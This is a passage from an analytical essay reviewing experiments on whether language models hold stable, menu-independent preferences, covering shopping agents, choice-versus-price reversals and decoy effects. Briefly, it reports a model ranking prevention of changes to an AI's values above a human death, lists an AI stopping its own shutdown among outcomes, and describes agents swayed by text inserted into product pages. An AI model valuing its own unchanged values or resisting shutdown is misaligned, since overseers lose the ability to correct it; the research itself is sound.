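A large, repeatable shift between settings may still reflect a change of role. A model writing a Reddit post may choose the country it expects such a post to praise, even if its own preferences stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the settings changed the model's preferences or its guess about what the user wanted. Shifts on the factual questions are harder to explain by role, because a news article and a video blog should agree on where people live longer. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices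 on life expectancy differed between settings in 6 of 10 comparisons.

The bare question isn't free of context either. It tended to produce formal, hedged reasoning like that of a school essay, and the models' rankings of countries in response to it were towards one end of their range. A researcher needs a reason to treat the bare question as showing the model's real preferences and the others as distorting them.

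### Which parts of a ranking survive

Trhlik and colleagues also repeated a smaller version of the *Utility Engineering* experiment in the five settings. They used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions, sums of money, animals saved, nuclear war, and an AI stopping its own shutdown. The correlation between rankings from two different settings averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Because stability counts for more when the prompts differ more, this is strong evidence that the models' broad ordering holds across settings.

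Much of that agreement comes from easy comparisons. Almost any sensible ranking puts curing Alzheimer's disease above receiving a dollar and a dollar above nuclear war. The rankings agreed less within a single topic. For deaths averted and years of life gained, the correlation between the two least similar settings averaged 0.71 across models, and was only 0.42 for Qwen3 30B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of the seven regions under the school-essay setting, but in none of them under the news, Reddit and bare-question settings.

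Exchange rates between outcomes moved more than the ranking did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure overstates the instability, because noise alone would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest. Any two settings differed by a factor of 1.55 on average. Similarly, in the dispute over how to word the original questions, GPT-4o's exchange rates changed sharply but its ranking of countries stayed the same. A forecaster can therefore rely on the broad ordering in a new setting, but not on specific exchange rates, such as how many dollars the model would trade for a life.

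### Cues about why someone is shopping

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) varied the reason for a purchase. They asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a chef's knife. A cue before the question suggested either pleasure or practicality. In one pair of cues, the buyer was either treating themselves after a small success or making an ordinary purchase. In another, the buyer was either considering an upgrade or making a routine replacement "without overpaying".

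The average model chose the premium product more than twice as often after a pleasure cue as after a practical one. Much of this difference is a reasonable response to information, since a buyer who doesn't want to overpay has told the model something about which product to choose.

The effect of the payment cue is harder to justify as an inference about the buyer. The buyer paid with either a gift card or a current account and kept any unspent balance in both cases, so a dollar saved was worth about the same. The gift card still raised premium choices by 36%, the smallest effect of the five pairs of cues, compared with 248% for the treat cue. This ranking is consistent with the models mostly using what the cues implied about the buyer, with some additional bias.

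Sun and colleagues also tested whether the cues changed how the models weighed price and quality. The theory of human choice they were testing predicts that a pleasure cue makes a buyer care less about price and more about quality. If the cue selected an ordering of that kind, both weights should move in the predicted directions. Both did so in only 26% of combinations of model and cue, and both moved the wrong way in 12%. The models' choices still responded to price and quality in the expected directions. Doubling the price of the premium product relative to the standard one lowered its share by 15 points on average, and doubling its relative quality score raised it by 44.

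A fixed bonus for the premium product doesn't fit perfectly either. It would shift the log-odds by the same amount everywhere, but when Sun and colleagues pooled scores from seven open-weight models, the shift was largest where the odds without a cue were close to even. They suggest that a cue about the kind of purchase adds more information in those cases.

In a further test, Sun and colleagues put eight other shopping questions before a question with no cue. The models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight carried practical cues and 74% of the time when all eight carried pleasure cues. The earlier questions concerned other products and showed no answers, so the models weren't copying past choices. The models may have assumed that the same person was still shopping. Sun and colleagues mention guesses about the user as a possible explanation for the context effects as a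 whole. They also note that the frontier models in their sample were the most sensitive.

### Agents that shop

The same kinds of effect appear when a model acts as well as when it answers questions. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models shop on a copy of a retail website. Each agent started with two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add one product to the basket. The researchers altered the pages before the agent read them, for example by adding "This product is a best seller!" under one title. They used 50 pairs of ordinary products, then 50 pairs with equal customer ratings, and then those same 50 pairs with prices also made equal.

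The table shows the effects, in percentage points, of viewing a product first and of adding a line of promotional text to its page. A negative order effect means the agent favoured the product it viewed second.

| Model | Order, ordinary pairs | Order, equal rating and price | Added text, ordinary pairs | Added text, equal rating | Added text, equal rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 92.7 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
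| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −39.5 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −23.5 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | −5.1 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | −4.1 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |

Order significantly affected the choices of four of the 17 models when the pairs were ordinary and 13 when they were matched, usually in favour of the product viewed second. As in the portfolio experiment, position mattered more when the options were close. GPT-4.1 Nano, by contrast, nearly always took the product it viewed first, and ratings, prices and added text moved its choices by less than three points. Its choices show no sign that it ranks the products.

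When ratings and prices were equal, the added text moved choices by about 10 to 60 points in 14 of the 17 models. Many of the added lines carry information, although Cherep and colleagues describe the effect as susceptibility to superficial cues. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" changes what the buyer receives, and "This product cannot be returned" describes a real drawback. The line with the largest effect was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site, which is some evidence of quality if the agent has no better information.

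Six of the models also received a sentence about the user. When it said that the user didn't trust experts, the effect of an expert recommendation almost vanished and sometimes reversed. When it said that the user valued experts highly, the agents followed the recommendation almost every time. Dreier's question requires this kind of check, and the results support the view that the agents treated recommendations as information about what the user would want.

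The results also suggest that most agents followed a simple rule. They chose by rating when ratings differed, by price when ratings were equal, and by the added text when both were equal. People's choices were less one-sided, and among 30 people who chose between the ordinary pairs, none of these features moved choices by more than 10 points. A rule that considers features in strict order of importance produces a complete and transitive ranking, so the text's larger effect on matched products is not a context effect. The rule produces cycles only if the agent ignores small differences in an earlier feature, as in Tversky's gambles. Cherep and colleagues did not test for cycles.

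### General principles and particular cases

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked each in ten paraphrases. They also gave the models specific cases and counted how often the choice followed the same principle. On average, the rate for the general questions differed from the rate for the specific cases by 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. They left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

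These figures are weak evidence for or against context-free preferences, because the cases often differ in their facts. GPT-4.1 answered that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five, but not into two people to save five. Someone who would accept one death but not two has a consistent preference ordering. If these were the only two cases, that person would still score 0.5 on Gu and colleagues' measure, because they endorse the principle both times but follow it only once.

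One pair of cases comes closer to a test of framing. GPT-4.1 had to choose a partner, first as Peter and then as Kate. Both had the same looks and income and chose between the same two profiles. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive person as Peter and the higher earner as Kate. When asked to explain Kate's choice, it talked about compatibility and stability and didn't mention gender. The reversal is systematic, but the prompt asked the model to play two different people, so the reversal may show only what GPT-4.1 expects men and women to want. A tighter comparison would keep the chooser and the options fixed and change only whether the model chooses between the options or puts a price on each.

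## Comparing what a model chooses with what it prices higher

Someone whose choices and prices come from one ordering should put the higher price on whichever of two gambles they choose.

### Reversals in people

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to lead people to choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average.

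In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 6% of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards for the odds and the possible loss. They don't adjust far enough, which inflates the price of a long shot. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this account. The ratio between the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with how many people priced the long shot higher, but hardly at all with how many chose the safer bet. The difference between the possible losses affected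 choices but not prices.

Simple carelessness doesn't fit the results. Suppose a share p of people truly prefer the safer bet, and everyone has one fixed chance of reporting the wrong favourite when choosing and another when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic solved for p(1 − p) and got values between 0.27 and 0.32 in three experiments. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so this model can't produce the data. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they reversed them.

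In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time. He priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. At his final prices, he would pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safer bet and sell that for 400. This would leave him with no bet and 150 fewer points, and he could then repeat the cycle.

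Nine of the 11 students interviewed changed at least one answer, three of them only after the interviewer explained this scheme. The other two refused. Most of those who changed an answer may have come to see the reversal as a mistake, but the interviewer also pressed harder when students resisted.

### Cycles or distorted prices

A reversal could mean that a person's preferences are circular, or that their ranking depends on how they have to answer. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, distinguished these explanations by adding choices between each bet and a sum of cash.

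Suppose someone chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. A researcher then has her choose between each bet and $5. If she takes the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safer bet, her choices form a cycle. If she takes $5 over both bets, her choices are transitive, and the $6 price overstates what the long shot is worth to her.

Only about 10% of the reversals involved a cycle. In nearly two-thirds, people overpriced the long shot, and in the rest they underpriced the safer bet or did both. Tversky and colleagues concluded that reversals happen mainly because people violate procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should give the same ranking.

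### The same test on four models

In 2026 a researcher ran a version of the choice and pricing test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The test used 28 pairs that each matched a safer bet with a long shot, plus eight dominance checks, which were pairs in which one bet was plainly better. Each model answered three questions about each pair, giving its preferred bet and a selling price for each bet. With three prompt formats, the lowest and highest reasoning settings, and ten repetitions, the experiment took 25,920 calls.

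Let p be the share of answers that choose the safer bet, and q the share of price comparisons in which it gets the higher price, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time, independently paired choices and prices disagree at a rate of 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. Some of this disagreement comes from random variation in the answers. But even if we pair choices with prices so that they agree as often as possible, they disagree at a rate of 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, which is a lower bound on the inconsistency.

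In the main prompt format, the average reversal rate was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Random answers would produce a rate of 50%, so the total rate is hard to interpret without knowing the direction of the reversals. The table compares the models' reversals with the human results.

| Experiment | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher | Difference, in points |
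|---|---|---|---|
| People, selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% | 39.4 |
| People, buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% | 14.4 |
| People, selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% | 27.3 |
| Four models, lowest reasoning settings | 38.9% | 9.5% | 29.4 |
| Four models, highest reasoning settings | 25.4% | 5.3% | 20.1 |

The last column equals p − q, so it doesn't depend on how the researcher pairs the answers. By this measure the models' reversals were about as lopsided as people's, although the bets were different.

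The average lower bound was 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest. These figures are somewhat too high, because ten answers per question give only a rough estimate of p and q. A model that answered by coin toss would show an apparent bound of about 16% on average. But random error is equally likely in either direction, so it can't explain the differences of 29.4 and 20.1 points.

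The models were rarely inconsistent on the dominance checks, so they could compare bets when one had both the higher probability and the larger prize. Reversals are easiest to produce when neither bet is clearly worth more. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose a gamble over a sure amount 99% of the time when the gamble was worth more on average, 3% when it was worth less and 28% when the two were worth the same.

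The researcher notes that the experiment doesn't show whether a model would contradict itself within one conversation, because the model got each question in a separate session. The researcher adds that the models may have learned the pattern from descriptions of the famous studies of people, and that they may switch between several ways of responding, each consistent by itself.

### How much noise can explain

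A positive lower bound doesn't by itself rule out a single preference ordering with noisy answers, because one procedure may be noisier than the other. A model that prefers the safer bet might choose it 90% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time because its prices vary a lot. The lower bound would then be 0.30, even though the same preference produced both sets of answers.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that if errors are equally likely to fall on either side of the true value, a chooser with one stable preference must favour the same option at least half the time in both tasks. Rates of 90% and 60% pass this test, while 80% and 35% fail it. The averages for the four models don't show how many of the 28 pairs fail.

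Skewed errors can produce any pair of rates, even if the errors average zero. But the most natural skew would make the reversals less common. If a model occasionally prices a long shot very high but is right on average, its typical price for that bet must be too low. The safer bet would then get the higher price more often.

A mixture of orderings is harder to rule out. If the same mixture governs both tasks and the model reports each ordering accurately, p equals q and the lower bound is zero. But O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a group of people with stable preferences can have a gap of up to 50 points if each person's errors are symmetric and some people make larger errors than others. The same calculation applies to a model that switches between orderings, so its rates could be 80% and 35%, but only if the amount of error depends on which ordering is in force. If the errors were the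 same for every ordering, a model that chose the safer bet 80% of the time would have to price it higher at least 40% of the time.

These allowances affect the human evidence too. When O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments using only the group percentages, they could statistically reject stable preferences in just 20%, even under their strictest assumptions. Data that linked each person's choices and prices allowed a sharper test, which rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groupings, assuming normally distributed preferences and errors. But choices were more cautious than prices, the classic direction, in only about half of the groupings.

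### Prices for flights, apartments and hotels

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of asking for a price. They gave six models a short description of a user's priorities. In one version, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item, such as a flight. In the other, they showed two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive.

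Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $300 for a flight listed at $220 and up to $400 for one listed at $360. The first offer is worth $80 more than it costs and the second $40 more, so a $40 discount on the second should make them equal. If the model instead gives $90 as the discount needed, that is $50 more than its valuations imply, but the first offer ranks higher either way.

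Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the average results from choosing and pricing. Depending on the model, the two methods differed by more than sampling error in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons. They clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, for a total of 19 out of 288 across all six models.

The size of the pricing errors also predicted reversals poorly. When Ford and colleagues fitted a single set of values as closely as possible to each model's answers, the typical error was 19% to 45% of the listed price for hotels, compared with 2% to 6% for flights and apartments. Yet only one of the 19 reversals involved hotels.

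These results are good evidence that the models' dollar values don't fit a single scale, as Ford and colleagues conclude. They are weaker evidence against an ordering, because answers can differ on how much better one offer is and still agree on which is better. The count of reversals may be too low, since it includes only comparisons in which both methods gave a clear winner. But some of the disagreement may not reflect inconsistent preferences, because only the second question listed prices, and the models may infer something about a hotel from a price of $1,000 a night.

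The models were also inconsistent when the kind of question stayed the same. Ford and colleagues changed one feature, such as an apartment's floor area, in steps and added up the price adjustments. GPT-OSS 120B's total differed from its direct answer for the whole change by an average of 8% of the listed price with two steps and 36% with 16. All six models had larger errors with 16 steps than with two, although the test used only four sequences. A model that slightly overstates every small difference would make this error even if it ranked all the apartments correctly.

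### Scores without money

Models that grade other models' responses show a similar mismatch. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that a grading model may prefer one response in a direct comparison but give it the lower score when grading the two separately. Finer-grained scores that preserved more of the model's uncertainty reduced these conflicts, which suggests that some of them arose because the original scores were too coarse to express the model's ranking.

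Forced comparisons can also exaggerate small differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of responses differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, but it still picked winners when comparing them in pairs. When the scores were almost equal, repeating the comparison often changed its verdict, which looks like noise, unlike the consistent tendency in the gambling experiments.

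### Deciding which answer to trust

If a model usually chooses the safer bet but usually prices the long shot higher, its choices and prices can't both reflect a single ordering with symmetric error. They also can't both accurately reflect a fixed mixture of orderings. But the model may still have a context-free ordering that one of the two procedures measures badly. Its prices might overstate the value of long shots, or its choices might be too cautious.

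There are independent reasons to distrust some models' prices. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), models answered survey questions about voting for a tax to fund watershed improvements. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years and the household's income was $75,000. In five of eight comparisons, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a whole region less than the local watershed inside it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every scored comparison of this kind and almost never voted for the $3,000 tax.

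Newer models may also reverse less often because they calculate expected value in both tasks. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, 2026) offered models a sure number of tokens or a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They estimated how many sure tokens the gamble was worth to each model, first from separate choices and then from a list showing all the sure amounts together. The estimate didn't change for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6, but moved by about 1.5 tokens for Claude Opus 5. This doesn't show that the first three would avoid the classic reversal, because the test had no long-shot gamble and the models never had to name a price.

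Asking the model to choose between each bet and an amount of cash would be a more direct test. If those choices rank the bets the same way as its choices between the bets, as people's mostly did, that would support the view that the model has a stable ordering and its prices distort it. If they match the ranking from its prices instead, the choices between the bets would be the more likely source of error. A third ranking would count against both explanations and make it more plausible that the model forms its preferences to suit the question.

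## Testing whether an added option changes the choice

Adding an option leaves the existing options unchanged and, unlike asking for a price instead of a choice, also keeps the question the same. This test bears most directly on menu-independence, which Thornley's shutdown theorem assumes.

### Three effects on one menu

Suppose a hospital has to hire one of two nurses and values clinical decision-making and patient care equally. Ann has 3 years' experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and Ben has 6 and 3. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) gave language models a prompt with these figures in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. The table shows how a third candidate tends to change people's choices between Ann and Ben.

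| Third candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care | Name of effect | Usual result in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal | 2 years | 5 years | Attraction | Ann gains on Ben |
| Dee | 1 year | 8 years | Compromise | Ann gains on Ben |
| Eve | 3 years | 6 years | Similarity | Ann loses ground to Ben |

Cal is worse than Ann at both skills, but better than Ben at patient care. Psychologists call an option like Cal a decoy because it is plainly worse than one of the existing options but not the other. Dee is more extreme than Ann without being plainly worse, so Ann becomes the middle candidate. Eve is almost identical to Ann and just as good, so she mostly takes choices that would have gone to Ann.

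Cal and Eve both resemble Ann but have opposite effects on her chances. An experimenter who adds "a similar option" without specifying whether it is worse than the original or equally good could therefore find that the original's chances rise or fall.

The effects also need different explanations. The rank-scoring rule of Basu Mallik and colleagues (3 points for first place on a skill, 2 for second and 1 for last) favours Ann if Cal applies, just as it favoured one of Wedell's gambles. If Dee applies instead, all three candidates get 4 points, so the rule doesn't favour Ann over Ben. It therefore can't explain a compromise effect in a policy's choices.

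### What a change in the shares rules out

Suppose a model chooses Ann 40% of the time and Ben 60%. These invented figures show three ways the shares could change when a third candidate applies.

| Result | Ann | Ben | Third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 60% | – |
| The odds shift | 38% | 50% | 12% |
| An existing option gains share | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| The favourite changes | 55% | 40% | 5% |

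A shift in the odds violates IIA but is weak evidence against an ordering, because it rules out little besides Luce's formula. A rise in Ann's share also violates regularity, which rules out a fixed mixture of orderings as well. A change of favourite matters most for predicting behaviour, because the model now usually makes the opposite choice.

However, a change of favourite doesn't always violate regularity. Suppose Ann leads Ben by 60% to 40% and then Eve applies. If Ann and Eve split Ann's share equally, they get 30% each and Ben becomes the favourite with 40%. Neither Ann's nor Ben's share has risen, so regularity holds, and a fixed mixture in which 60% of answers put patient care first would produce this result. Researchers therefore need to report the shares as well as the winner.

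### Decoys in older language models

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), an early test, compared language models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The models chose between two products, such as phones or cars, with different prices and quality ratings. The researchers then added a decoy that was worse than one of the products, called the target. The decoy cost 25% or 50% more than the target, had a quality rating 10 to 20 points lower, or both. The score is the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it, so a positive score means that adding the decoy increased the target's share, which violates regularity.

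| Model | Tuned? | Score, cheaper product as target | Score, dearer product as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | No | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 DaVinci-003 | Yes | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| T5 | No | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Flan-T5 | Yes | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | No | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | −0.03 | 0.24 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies human-like biases, but their decoy results support this less clearly than their results on two other biases. A model that picked at random would choose the target half the time from two products and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −0.17. The untuned GPT-3 scored about that, so part of the rise after tuning may show only that the model had stopped picking at random. Flan-T5's scores don't look like an attraction effect either, because a decoy should help its target whether the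 target is cheap or expensive. Adding a third product may just have made Flan-T5 more likely to choose the cheapest.

The hiring experiment gives clearer evidence. Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two candidates for each of six jobs, then to choose again with a decoy added. They averaged the results over every order of the candidates. They calculated GPT-3.5's choice probabilities from its token scores and estimated GPT-4's by drawing 100 answers in each of six orders.

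Adding the decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4, which violates regularity. For the sixth job, mechanical engineer, GPT-4 showed the effect once the decoy had the same degree as the target.

Valkanova and Yordanov also tried decoys with every combination of qualifications. A decoy who was worse than only the target or only the competitor helped that candidate, while one who was worse than both made little difference. A longer prompt or a larger field of applicants would not produce this pattern. GPT-4 also favoured the middle candidate when the third was extreme, like Dee, but GPT-3.5 did so less. Warning the models about the decoy effect did not remove it.

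The main weakness is that the experiment was designed to produce a tie. The prompt said that the two skills were equally important, and the candidates' years of experience mirrored each other. A model that is indifferent between Ann and Ben, or has a preferential gap between them, still has to choose one, and it could choose based on Cal's presence without ranking either of them differently. Giving Ben one extra year of experience, then two, would show whether the decoy still changes the choice when Ben is the stronger candidate.

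The effect still matters in practice. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could submit a second, slightly worse CV under another name to improve the chances of the first.

In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) report attraction, compromise and similarity effects in several GPT models. They also report a repulsion effect, in which adding a decoy makes a model less likely to choose the option that the decoy resembles. The set of options still affected the models' responses when they were asked for suggestions or for pros and cons instead of a decision.

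Classic decoy menus appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may have learned how people respond to them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models that imitate particular people for attraction and compromise effects, using newly written product menus that the models could not have seen in training.

Decoy experiments have tested older models than those now in use. Buchanan and Foster tested newer ones, but the portfolio they added was worse than both of the others, and in the hiring experiment an option like that had little effect. We therefore can't tell from Buchanan and Foster's IIA scores whether the newer models would show an attraction effect.

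### Choosing an action from different menus

PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for a software library that tests choices for consistency, covers more menus for each decision. GPT-4o-mini chose actions in five kinds of office task, such as screening job applicants or moderating posts, each with five possible actions. For every case, the researchers offered all ten pairs of actions and five of the ten possible sets of three.

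At temperature 0, with one answer per menu, a single ranking of the actions fit all 15 choices in 74% to 92% of cases, depending on the task. Adding a third action reversed the choice between two existing ones 37 times across 1,250 three-action menus. Each reversal also violates regularity, because an existing action's share rose from 0% to 100%.

In one case, an applicant had five years' experience with the programming language Python but no computer science degree. GPT-4o-mini chose a phone interview over putting the application on hold. When automatic rejection was also available, it chose to put the application on hold. In most of the job-screening reversals, adding an extreme action likewise shifted the choice towards the middle one. In content moderation, adding a lenient action could instead shift the choice towards a harsher one. GPT-4o-mini chose to remove a post and give its author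 a strike rather than suspend the author. When approving the post was also possible, it chose suspension.

Random sampling doesn't explain most of the reversals. When the researchers repeated each question 20 times at temperature 0.7, only 8% to 12% of menus produced mixed answers. But PrefGraph's description doesn't mention varying the order of the actions, so some of the reversals may be order effects. The model may also have inferred something from the list of actions about what the employer considered normal, as the diner did about the kitchen from the frog's legs.

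The reversals also occurred in easy cases. In content moderation, a single ranking explained the choices in all of the ambiguous cases but only 60% of those labelled clear. If the menu mattered only when actions were close in value, we would expect the opposite. This is partly because the model sometimes refused to choose from a list of mild actions and named a severe one that wasn't on it. PrefGraph counts this as an inconsistency, but a rule against being too lenient explains it better.

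### Removing noise from the comparison

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a more careful test in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, using 299,463 calls to the decision model Jev. They fixed their hypotheses, questions and analysis code before collecting results. Jev classified short texts, for example by deciding what a bank customer was asking about. Every question had a correct answer.

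For each text, the researchers picked the correct label, A, and the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability, B. They measured the log-odds of A against B, then added a third label and measured them again. They averaged each measurement over both orders of A and B. They restricted this analysis to the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, for which Jev had given both labels at least a 5% probability.

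Jev gives slightly different probabilities when someone repeats an identical call, so even an added label with no effect would appear to shift the odds. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every set of labels twice. For each text they calculated

y = ΔL² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2

where ΔL is the change in log-odds after adding the label, n₃ is the difference between two runs with three labels, and n₂ is the difference between two runs with two labels. If the noise is independent from run to run, it inflates ΔL² by the same amount, on average, as the term subtracted. The average of y is then the average squared shift that the added label caused. Its square root gives the typical size of the shift.

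The size of the shift ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 nats in the two main datasets, depending on the label added. A nat is a unit of natural-log odds, so these shifts multiply or divide the odds by about 1.2 to 1.7. Random variation between runs was 0.15 to 0.17 nats for the same comparisons.

When the researchers added an irrelevant news topic to a list of banking questions, Jev gave it about 0.1% of the probability, but the log-odds between A and B still typically shifted by 0.20 nats. If A started at 70%, that shift would take it to about 66% or 74%. Because the new label took almost no probability, either A or B must have gained about four points. Rajput and colleagues leave a direct test of regularity for future work, but their figures already imply that it fails for many individual texts, which couldn't happen under a fixed mixture of orderings.

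When the added label was not a paraphrase of B, it changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of all the banking texts. Repeating the same call changed the top choice in about 1%.

Replacing the labels with neutral names such as "Option 37" and moving their meaning into a description did not reduce the effect. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call changed the average probability of A by less than 0.0006. The shift therefore came from the other labels on the list, not from the extra text.

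Rajput and colleagues found no attraction effect. Adding a label similar to B took probability from B and moved the log-odds towards the correct answer by 0.10, which is a similarity effect. However, the similar labels were not inferior versions of B in the way that Cal is an inferior version of Ann, so the experiment doesn't show how Jev would respond to a true decoy. The researchers list tests with decoys and compromise options as future work.

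### Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer

Rajput and colleagues also added a clone, a paraphrase of the wrong answer B. Under Luce's rule, the paraphrase has the same strength as B and takes probability from A and B in proportion to what each had. In Tversky's rival theory, elimination by aspects (1972), a chooser picks a feature, discards every option without it, and repeats. A paraphrase has the same features as the original, so the two should split B's probability, and A's should not change.

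| | Correct answer | Original wrong answer | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Luce's rule predicts | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The Luce prediction for the correct answer is 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.344 + 0.344), or about 0.49. Jev's actual figure was 0.640, close to what elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the two wordings' combined share, so Jev didn't treat them as equivalent.

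Jev clearly violates IIA here, but this is reasonable because listing a wrong answer twice doesn't make it more likely to be right. Since neither original label gained share, a fixed mixture of orderings could also produce these averages. The small shifts after adding an irrelevant news topic are therefore stronger evidence against a fixed mixture than the much larger shift after adding a paraphrase.

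The experiment shows that evaluation can depend on the menu, but it doesn't show what Jev values. A classifier can have one unchanging aim, to pick the correct label, and still estimate the probabilities differently when the list changes. To apply the result to preferences between outcomes, we must also assume that models evaluate outcomes in the same way.

### The cost of scoring each option separately

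One way to remove menu dependence is to score each option separately. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes/no question about each label and took the ratios of the probabilities. With this method, adding labels changed the ratios by at most 0.02 nats. However, the highest-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's ordinary choice from the same list. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69% for separate scoring and 85% for choosing from the list.

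Kev-4B, which always scores options independently, was slightly more accurate than Jev when choosing between two plausible labels (74.7% against 72.9%), but less accurate with 255 labels, most of them unrelated to the text (57.8% against 62.7%). A third system read its probabilities from a small Qwen model with the whole list in its prompt. Its odds shifted most, by 0.7 to 1.1 nats, yet it was the least accurate of the three. Including the alternatives in the input can help a model choose, but its choices can also depend heavily on the menu without becoming more accurate.

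With long lists, too, the odds can change much more than the winner. Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, tested Laya, an open model that classifies texts in a similar way, with up to 24 labels in this part of the study. Each time they doubled the number of labels, the log-odds of the correct label against a fixed rival rose by 0.24 to 2.07 nats. They also predicted Laya's accuracy on the full list from its choices between pairs, counting a text as correct if the right label beat every rival. The predicted accuracy was within 5 points of the actual accuracy, but probabilities calculated from the pairs were wrong by 9 to 23 points on average.

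The winner also sometimes changed between the pairwise comparisons and the full list. In 22% to 38% of Laya's errors on the full list, the correct label had beaten every other label in pairwise comparisons. Some of these errors may be order effects, since reordering the full list alone changed 2% to 19% of Laya's answers.

### Menu effects in an agent with one objective

Researchers can test more directly whether a menu effect can coexist with a single objective by using reinforcement learning, because they choose the objective. In *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Chen, Chang and Howes trained an agent to choose among three gambles, each with a stated chance of winning and a prize. The agent received a reward of 1 for choosing the gamble with the highest expected value and −1 for choosing any other.

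Before choosing, the agent could calculate a gamble's expected value or compare the probabilities or prizes of two gambles. Both the calculations and the comparisons contained errors. Each calculation carried a penalty of 0.1 and each comparison a penalty of 0.01, so the agent had to learn which ones were worth making. It trained on 3 million samples.

The trained agent showed attraction, compromise and similarity effects, all with the same policy and the same levels of noise and cost. In the attraction test, two gambles had equal expected value, and a third, the decoy, was worse than one of them in both respects. The agent more often chose the gamble that was better than the decoy. When the researchers made the decoy neutral between the other two gambles, this difference disappeared, as it does in people.

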